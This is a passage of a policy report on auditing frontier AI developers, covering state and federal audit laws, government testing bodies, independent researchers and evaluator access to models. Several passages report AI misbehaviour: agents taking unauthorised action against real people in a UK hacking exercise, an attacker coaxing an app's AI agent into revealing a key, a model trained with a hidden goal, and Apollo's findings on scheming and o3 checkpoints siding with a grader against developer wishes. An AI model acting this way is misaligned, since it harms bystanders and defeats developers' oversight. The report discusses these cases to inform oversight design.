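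The biggest weakness is that companies write the frameworks they must follow. Suppose one developer promises to finish five named tests of hacking ability before every release, and another promises to test for it "as appropriate". If both finish a test two days after launch, the auditor would report a deviation at the first company but might find nothing wrong at the second. The Act requires each framework to cover certain topics but sets no minimum level of safety, so companies that make vague promises could fare better in audits.

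The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore pay no more in penalties than Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost. Embarrassment would probably deter a well-known company more than the fine would.

### Which models the Illinois audit would miss

The threshold of 10^26 training operations is a way to identify the most capable models without testing them, but it may already be failing. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer operations than that.

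Anthropic would probably still need an annual audit. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, and "most" is consistent with at least one such model. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million. But the Act applies to a company that "trains, or initiates the training of" such a model, and lawyers could argue about whether a company still qualifies if it trained one years ago and has trained only smaller ones since.

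The scope of the audit is a bigger problem. The framework has to cover the company's frontier models, which the Act defines by the same threshold. The duties to publish risk assessments before a release and to report serious incidents also apply only to those models. If Anthropic's best model used 8 × 10^25 operations and an older, weaker one used 2 × 10^26, the audit would have to cover the weaker model but could ignore the better one. The company might include both voluntarily, but the audit would then depend on its goodwill again.

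The Act's method of counting closes part of the gap. Developers must add the computing used for the original training run to that used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train and another 4 × 10^25 to improve would total 1.1 × 10^26 and count as a frontier model. Kaplan's figures might therefore be higher under the Illinois rules if they left out some of that later work. The Act does not specify how to treat computing that a company uses on one model to produce training data for another, which could make a large difference to the total.

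A company also makes the first calculation of how much computing it used to train its models. If it decides that none of them crosses the threshold, it will not hire an auditor, so no auditor will check that decision. The attorney general would struggle to check it from outside, since Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

Better training methods will widen the gap. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 operations in January 2026 would take 10^26 by January 2028, when the audit duty begins, and fall below the threshold soon afterwards. Companies will also train larger models, so some will stay above the threshold. But a dangerous ability that once appeared only in covered models could become common in models that nobody has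 to audit.

Lawmakers could lower the computing threshold, but that might bring in many harmless models and would work only until training methods improved again. They could use tests of ability instead, but then a company would need a trustworthy evaluation to learn whether the law applied to it. The simplest fix would be to keep the threshold for deciding which companies need an audit, but have the audit cover all of a company's most capable models, however much computing they used. The state's emergency management agency may recommend changes to the Act in its first annual report, which is not due until January 2029.

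### California's register

California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, controls who may audit AI systems, but the state does not require frontier developers to have an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, which covers the 2025 version of the bill, lists Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition as supporters and industry associations, including TechCA, as opponents.

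According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows the framework that SB 53 requires would probably have to register, but an evaluator who only measures a model's ability to break into networks probably would not.

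To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, any certifications, a list of the laws it audits against, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also submit its standard procedure, but may redact trade secrets. Auditors don't have to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct through the site, and the agency can remove an auditor after notifying it and giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

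The rules on the work itself are stricter. Auditors may not check their own work or have interests in a client that would impair their judgement. They must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years and describe any important gaps in the access they received. The team must have the necessary knowledge and skills between them, but the agency does not test this before they start. Their reports go to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish them.

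Licensed accountants must register too, but if they follow their own profession's rules, the law treats them as meeting AB 1405's requirements on independence, competence and the contents of reports. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This saves accountants from having to follow two similar sets of rules. But if the agency later adopts a tougher competence standard for AI auditors, accountants will be treated as meeting it when they do assurance work under their existing professional standards. Those standards do require competence, but the main objection to giving accountants this work is their lack of technical training, so competence is the wrong requirement to relax for them.

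The legislature also weakened the bill before passing it. The April 2025 version of *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (Bauer-Kahan and Wiener, 2025) would have barred auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information without written permission, except in listed circumstances such as a subpoena, an official inquiry or a review of the auditor's work by other professionals. The final law has no such rule. Accountants are still bound by their professional code, but other auditors' duty of confidentiality depends mainly on their contracts.

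This is a loss for both developers and auditors. A developer deciding whether to open its files could have relied on a legal duty of confidentiality as well as a contractual one. Auditors could have pointed to a standard list of exceptions, including one for answering regulators' questions, when a client proposed a stricter agreement.

The draft also barred auditors from joining a client's staff for 12 months after an audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. The draft's ban on auditing a former employer within 12 months now applies only to people whose old job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, what they would be auditing. This narrower ban may be a reasonable compromise in a field with so few specialists, many of whom have worked at AI companies,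 but the 12-month ban on joining a client would have done more to stop auditors from going easy on companies they hope to work for.

The draft law covered only audits that a state statute required, and there were few of these. The final version also covers voluntary audits of compliance with state law, so the register could include firms that check hiring software as well as frontier models.

### Verifiers that no company has to use

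Fathom's idea also became law in California, but without most of the provisions that would have created demand for it. By early 2026, SB 813 no longer offered developers the presumption of reasonable care. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a later version would have created a state commission to write one set of standards for complying with the law and a more demanding set for exceeding it. The legislature removed the commission too and gave a smaller version of its job to the Government Operations Agency.

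The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must explain their methods and show that they are competent. The agency must consider whether they employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the standards. The agency has no deadline for designating the first IVO.

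SB 813 states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. An audit under its standards can count as evidence in a lawsuit, but it doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore have much less reason to take part than they did under the 2025 version. Unless insurers or large buyers of AI start to ask for an IVO's report, the programme could end up like the FDA's private reviewer programme, which has a proper system of approval but few customers.

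Under the two California laws, every auditor who sells compliance audits must register, but registration involves no test of competence. Designation as an IVO does require proof of competence, but it is optional. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* therefore overstates the laws' effect when it describes them as creating a state licensing process for IVOs. California would come much closer to licensing if it allowed only designated IVOs to carry out certain audits.

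### Virginia and Congress

A Virginia bill originally provided for the state's information technology agency to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only orders a study, giving a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, including whether anyone could measure the risks. If the commission favours a framework, it must also examine whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme. The Transparency Coalition hopes legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

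The most ambitious plan is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a federal discussion draft from June 2026 by House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to audit them within a year of the law's passage, and again every six months. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would issue the licences.

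An applicant would have to submit a plan that set out its tests and audit methods, how it would make companies fix problems, and how it would keep up with new technology. The director could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The director would have to revoke the licence if the IVO stopped following the plan, lost its independence or relied on methods that technology had made obsolete.

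Auditors would also have wider powers than in Illinois. They could request access to staff and systems as well as documents, and any security restrictions would have to be narrowly tailored to protecting confidential information. Their report to the director would describe any important limits on access. Most importantly, the IVO would judge whether the company's framework was good enough, as well as whether the company followed it, so a company could no longer count on passing by promising to test "as appropriate".

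But the draft's standard for acceptable precautions is hard to audit against. A company meets it if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is. Two competent auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree about the value of faster medical research, or about the chance that a model escapes control. The judgement is as much political as technical, and a private firm paid by the developer is poorly suited to make it.

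Another provision could discourage good firms from applying. The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable safety, even if the IVO had done its work carefully. This would give auditors a strong reason to be strict, but firms might not enter a business in which they could lose their licence because of one client. Stricter vetting in Europe left too few notified bodies, and device makers had to queue for them. A similar shortage could occur under this proposal, because every developer would need an auditor within a year.

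The draft also uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, so it shares the gap in the Illinois Act. But it covers any company that "has trained" such a model, which removes the doubt about developers that did so in the past. The director would recommend updates to the definition every year. A separate part of the draft addresses the "federalization" of state laws on AI development, so the draft could displace the Illinois audit if it passes. The Illinois Act already lets developers comply by following certain federal rules instead, but only if those rules require substantially equivalent independent audits.

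### The White House accord

At the federal level, AI companies have so far made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls voluntary. The companies promised to establish controls on their systems, monitor them internally, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have a board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the accord was "morally binding" and left room for federal legislation.

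The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted, including 31 December for hiring an external auditor. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor, agree on its access and check for conflicts of interest, so companies are likely to turn to firms they already know. Under the deadlines, companies will also hire their auditors a month before they have to put minimum standards for their technical controls in place. The auditors could use this time to help find gaps in those standards, but if they help write them, they will later be checking their own work.

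Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells this kind of audit and would benefit from a rule that favoured established providers, but her description of the gap is hard to dispute. Under the accord, a signatory could hire a demanding evaluator with deep access, or a consultancy that spends a week reading its policies, and announce either one as its external auditor.

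### Demand before gatekeepers

| Date | Measure | What is due | Who must act | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | White House accord | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, announce a timetable for technical controls | Six signatories | No |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois Act | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | White House accord | Have minimum standards for controls in place; aim to hold a board committee meeting | Six signatories | No |
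| 1 January 2028 | Illinois Act | Publish a safety framework; begin yearly audits | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| 1 January 2028 | California SB 813 | Set criteria and procedures for designating IVOs | State agency | Yes |
| 1 January 2029 | California AB 1405 | Open the register; unregistered auditors may no longer sell covered audits | State agency and auditors | Yes |
| 1 January 2029 | Illinois Act | Publish the first annual report, with any recommended changes to the Act | State agency | Yes |

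If these dates hold, companies will be hiring auditors for two years before California's register opens, and Illinois has no register. The first auditors will set many of the profession's habits while nobody controls entry to it. However, regulators who wait can learn from real audits before they decide what an examination should contain. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment "an open technical and policy challenge", and a licence that fixed today's methods might keep out people with better ones. But regulators will learn little unless they can read the reports without redactions, which Illinois does not guarantee.

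The audit duty may also create too little work to support a profession. If ten developers fell under the Illinois Act and each paid $1 million a year, the market would be worth $10 million a year. That could support a few specialist teams, each dependent on a handful of clients. A larger profession would need more expensive audits at higher assurance levels, or work for the many companies that build products on frontier models. California's register covers auditors who serve that wider market, but the state would still have to give those companies a reason to hire them.

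## The case for government examiners and for unlicensed researchers

Governments could examine AI companies with their own staff, as they do with restaurants, instead of leaving the job to private firms that the companies pay. Academics, journalists and campaigners can also test any AI product the public can use, and some people fear that a licensing scheme would exclude them.

### Why public bodies might do the most sensitive tests

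If a model explains how to build a nuclear weapon, a private tester might have no lawful way to check the explanation, because the information needed may be classified. A government physicist with a security clearance could compare the explanation with the classified information. She doesn't depend on the developer for her salary, and if lawmakers allowed it, her employer could demand access to a model or keep it off the market.

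*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) bases a broader argument on nine case studies, mostly of American industries. It divides an audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. Public bodies did more of this work in industries with few companies, and also where the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and a failure could badly hurt outsiders. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials judge only the auditors. In aviation, officials take a large part in all three steps.

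Frontier AI has few developers and meets the other conditions, so the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in the tests that matter most for safety, especially those that need deep access. A private market under public supervision could handle most black-box tests and audits of a company's governance and security. Even with this help, the public body might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

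The nine cases show who does the checking but, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, not how well they do it. Aviation is an awkward example for them because the FAA left much of the safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing's employees. Secret information and harm to outsiders are a stronger argument than the practice of other industries.

### What government testers do now

The American testers work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Their office began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with CAISSI when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots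 toward safety* (2026) reports that these agreements cover tests before and after a model's release.

Desmarais reported in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (2026) that the testers look for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They can examine models with some safeguards removed. Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026) reports that they had done more than 40 assessments by May, including some of unreleased models. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, their national-security group draws on the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. A private evaluator would struggle to assemble that range of expertise.

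The office gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

Britain's AI Security Institute gives models internet access and switches off some safety filters to find out what they could do if misused. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and told the public a week later. Because such tests can go wrong, public examiners need supervision too, even when they disclose incidents openly.

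The British testers also depend on developers to hand over their models, and on the American government not to object. In September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The White House then reversed its decision, The Straits Times reported on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph.

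Testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union belong to a network that completed its first guidance on good practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods could let countries share the work of testing, with a small country relying on a larger one's tests, but only if the larger country has access to the models.

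### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June gave the leading role to national-security agencies. They must develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), then allows a developer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

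Press reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the public may get the model later than the trusted partners do. An earlier version of the order asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The testing is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of models.

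A month, about the length of a short AAL-1 audit, could be enough to learn a good deal about one model's ability to hack. But the order doesn't direct examiners to check whether the company follows its own safety policy or has a riskier model it hasn't submitted. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow or the review was too short.

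The government's examiners have security clearances but lack the legal authority that would most distinguish them from private auditors, so a developer can turn them away. Still, the government can sometimes act on a danger in ways no auditor could. In June it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the episode chaotic.

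### Secrecy and political pressure

The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government worries about. But the administration has kept more than the questions secret. When it finalised the tests in August, a White House official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The White House planned to share the details only with selected companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), and had still not published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

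If only the NSA and the developer see a result, it gives nobody else any assurance. The public learns more from METR's work on Anthropic, even though that work is heavily redacted.

CAISSI used to be more open. It published reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, which included security weaknesses that would matter to any business considering the models. In June the press reported that officials had told CAISSI to stop publishing its findings. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISSI publish as much as possible, partly because other researchers could build on the results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

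ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, however, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. Outsiders can therefore comment on the government's methods but can't see how particular models performed. The government could fix much of this by publishing a short conclusion about each model and keeping the evidence classified, much as financial auditors publish an opinion and keep their working papers private.

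Political pressure is harder to fix. The centre's director lost his job within days of his appointment in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the office could soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence.

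The critics have the better argument, because the June order also aims to extend America's "global AI dominance". Officials who find a serious fault in a leading American model may have to report it to people who want that model to succeed. A private auditor has a similar conflict with each client, but an auditor working for someone else may not, whereas pressure from the White House could affect every test the government runs.

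The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's standards. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from AI developers. But they depend on the government for their work, so they would be better placed to catch the NSA's technical mistakes than to resist the White House.

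Government secrecy doesn't guarantee security either. The Congressional Research Service noted that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen its background-check records on 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances.

### A fault that uninvited researchers found

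Independent researchers need no clearance or contract to test a public product. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sent them to each system and compared the errors by sex and skin colour.

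IBM's system misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. The companies had not reported this gap. All three systems were at least 87% accurate overall, so an auditor who required only 85% overall accuracy would have passed them all.

The companies improved their systems after seeing the results. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% at IBM, 4.1% at Face++ and 1.5% at Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests publicity helped, although nobody had measured the Amazon and Kairos systems earlier to see whether they were improving too.

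Buolamwini and Gebru succeeded because they asked a question that no one could answer from the companies' published figures. They needed only black-box access, and they could publish without a client's permission. When anyone can download a model's weights, researchers can also study its internals.

But outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps for its own staff, and they couldn't have found the late safety test in the AAL-2 example. They choose what to test based on their own interests and may never return to check whether a problem was fixed. Some are careless, and a few may publish details that help criminals. They can also face legal threats or lose their accounts for testing a product without permission.

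### The fear of gatekeeping

Licensing could make this kind of research harder if it led companies, courts or journalists to take only licensed people seriously. It could also narrow what gets studied, because licensed auditors check against criteria already agreed, and those may leave out the people a system harms. The Illinois audit, for instance, does not cover emotional dependence on chatbots.

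The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, considered this problem during the Biden administration. Its *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) warned that credential requirements could unduly narrow participation, and that strict or concentrated control of credentials could leave too few evaluators. It suggested that openness about an audit's methods and goals might be the most important check on quality. That makes sense for research like *Gender Shades*, where a sceptic can collect more photographs and repeat the test. It works less well for a private audit, because readers may know exactly which files the auditor examined but have no access to them.

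Although NTIA had reservations about credentials, it said certification for AI auditors needed development and wanted more people to train for the work. It also noted that evaluators who sign nondisclosure agreements may be unable to tell the public what they find. The public may therefore learn less if a company invites more researchers in than if some of them stay outside.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) focuses more on what assessors examine. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

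The law's audit criteria are narrow. They require employers to compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. Employers also decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to cover it. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Outsiders could not tell whether each of the other employers had broken the law or had no software that it covered. The students had no audit licences, but they documented that an official audit scheme was working badly.

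Raji's work on other industries with Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho led them to support licensing, which she might have been expected to oppose. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), they wrote that the evidence "strongly supports training, standardization, and accreditation" for outside AI auditors. They thought professional standards could protect auditors from retaliation by limiting the conditions under which auditors would be liable. They also concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold companies to account. In their version, accreditation helps outsiders challenge a company from a stronger position. Whether it does so in practice depends on who can qualify, and an expensive exam designed around large accounting firms would exclude many of the people Raji wants to help.

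### How all three could work together

Finance has had licensed auditors and public regulators for decades, but other people still uncover many frauds that both miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them and journalists 13%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The figures understate what auditors do because they exclude frauds that strict auditors prevented. But they are good evidence that licensing auditors does not remove the need for other people to investigate, or prevent them from doing so.

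Governments and private firms already divide some of the work of testing AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) reported on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and the data company Scale AI built the test with CAISSI. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models and found that models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

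Scale wants officials to judge the results and decide what to do about them. This fits the three steps Stein and colleagues describe, with a private firm helping to design the test and a public body judging the evidence. But Scale has a conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025. Officials would be wise to have someone else check both the test questions and the answers.

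A sensible division of labour would give each group the tasks it does best:

| Task | Who does it better | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a model knows how to make weapons | Government examiners | They can use classified information |
| Check a developer's records, staff and release decisions all year | Licensed private auditors | They can specialise in this work, and governments lack the staff |
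| Test public products in many languages and everyday situations | Unlicensed researchers | There are more of them, and they need no invitation |
| Find harms that no law or company policy mentions | Unlicensed researchers | They choose their own questions |
| Inspect auditors and remove bad ones | Government | Auditors should not depend on clients or competitors for their licences |
| Decide whether the public should bear a risk | Government | Voters can hold it responsible |

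The groups also need ways to use one another's findings. An auditor should have to investigate credible public reports of a fault and report what she found in her conclusion. For example, researchers who suspect that a chatbot encourages users to harm themselves may have only a few dozen conversations as evidence, but an auditor could check the company's logs to see how often it happens. A government tester who finds a dangerous ability could tell the auditor which safeguards to examine without revealing the classified test.

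The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. It could pay universities and small nonprofits for work that no developer would commission. But an organisation that controlled both funding and credentials could become the gatekeeper that NTIA warned about.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this danger by limiting what a licence controls. They could require a licence to sign a mandatory audit or see confidential files, and state that anyone may test a public model and publish the results without one. California's register could leave some researchers unsure whether they have to register, because the law covers people who "conduct" certain audits as well as those who sell them. One example is a professor who checks, without pay, whether a developer is complying with state law.

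## Can evaluators see enough without exposing trade secrets?

A developer that agrees to an outside examination still has to decide what to show the examiner. Many evaluators say that a model's answers alone can't support strong conclusions about its safety. Developers fear that deeper access would reveal their training methods, help thieves copy the model weights, or let rivals build cheap imitations by training on a model's raw reasoning.

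METR's experience gives developers some reason to worry. In August 2026 METR described two security failures from earlier that year. In the first, in March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material put an AI-written app online, and a bug silently disabled its login. An attacker got the app's AI agent to reveal a key to a developer's public models, then used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and the developer had supplied the credits free.

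In May, hackers probed METR's systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database that included some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the exposed database and reported it. METR found no sign that the hackers had reached any non-public data, but the hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, so METR seems to have been partly lucky.

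Secrets are also stolen from developers themselves, and Brundage and colleagues cite thefts of AI research from at least two frontier companies. But every evaluator who holds a copy of a developer's secrets adds another place they can be stolen from.

### Degrees of access

The danger depends on what the evaluator gets. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from a British defence think tank, therefore includes a matrix of access and risk. The main degrees of access are roughly these:

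| Access | What the evaluator gets | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, as a customer sees them | Little that customers can't already see |
| Extended black-box | Several versions, filters switched off, raw reasoning, the probability the model gives each possible next word | Dangerous answers, and reasoning that rivals could train on |
| Logs | Records of the developer's tests and of how people have used the model | Customers' data and internal projects |
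| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further on chosen examples | A version with its safeguards removed |
| Model internals | The weights, and the numbers the model computes as it works | The model itself |
| Training records | Training data, versions saved along the way, the rewards used, computing records | Training methods |
| Documents and staff | Risk assessments, meeting notes, incident reports, interviews | Business plans and embarrassing mistakes |

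Full access to a model's internals is called white-box access, and partial access is called grey-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) points out that evaluators also need information about the model and enough time. An evaluator who has the weights for two days may learn less than one who has an ordinary account for two months.

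Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help anyone grow a dangerous virus because the relevant papers were removed from its training data. An evaluator with black-box access asks the model 500 multiple-choice questions with five options each. The model refuses to answer 450 and gets most of the rest wrong. She can conclude that customers who ask in these ways won't get much help, but she can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, is refusing to share it, or sits behind a filter that blocks the questions.

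With the filters off, a version of the model trained without refusals answers every question and gets 20% right, the same as guessing. Its raw reasoning contains no sign that it is holding back. These results seem to support the claim, but the evaluator then finds in the test logs that the developer's own staff scored 35% with a better prompt.

She fine-tunes the model on 100 of the questions, and its score on the other 400 rises to 60%. If the two sets cover different facts, training on the 100 could not have taught the model the answers to the other 400, so it must already have contained much of the material. With access to the model's internals, she might be able to confirm this by checking whether it represents the right answer while giving a wrong one, though such methods are still unreliable.

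The training records show that the developer's software removed papers in English but missed the translations. An engineer tells her in an interview that the team discovered this a month before release, and a memo shows that managers decided to rely on the filters.

The black-box evaluator would have found nothing to contradict a false claim. But she could have properly checked a narrower claim, for example that the public product refuses common requests for help with viruses. A developer that wants to keep its training records private can reduce the access an audit needs by claiming less. If it claims that a model lacks an ability, it can't reasonably offer only evidence about what customers see.

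### The argument over black-box access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access at a time when most outside audits of leading models relied on asking the model questions and examining its answers. They argued that white-box access lets auditors design stronger attacks, study how a model reaches its answers and fine-tune it. They also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documents and internal test results, so that they could scrutinise how a company built its model and target their own tests better. Auditors should also disclose what access they had, they argued, because readers need to know this to interpret the results.

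The paper discusses technical, physical and legal protections against the security risks. Apollo Research, three of whose staff were co-authors, mentions in its summary a secure room like those governments use for classified documents.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. By contrast, an evaluator who studies the weights may find knowledge that no customer could extract, and wrongly conclude that the product is dangerous.

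These positions are compatible, because outputs can reveal a fault but are weak evidence that a system has none. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only outputs to show that commercial systems misclassified darker-skinned women, but the same method could not have shown that a system had no hidden faults.

Anthropic researchers tested the value of deeper access in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and training data, and all of them found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed. This is good evidence for Casper's side, but it comes from only four teams and one hidden goal. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

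Apollo Research argues that even full access to a finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A model might begin to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it. In July 2026, Apollo Research called for outsiders to examine the versions of the model saved during training, the training data and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

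MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that supports part of Apollo's argument. Apollo took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run and fine-tuned them on made-up documents. In one scenario, a late version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. So a model's behaviour can change a lot during training. The experiment doesn't show that models later learn to hide such behaviour, which is the part that most needs evidence. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard.

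### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Outside testers often get early versions of models. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of these versions since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. OpenAI also helps evaluators publish detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, in autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with British and American government testers to strengthen the companies' safeguards, for which the developers gave "deep system access".

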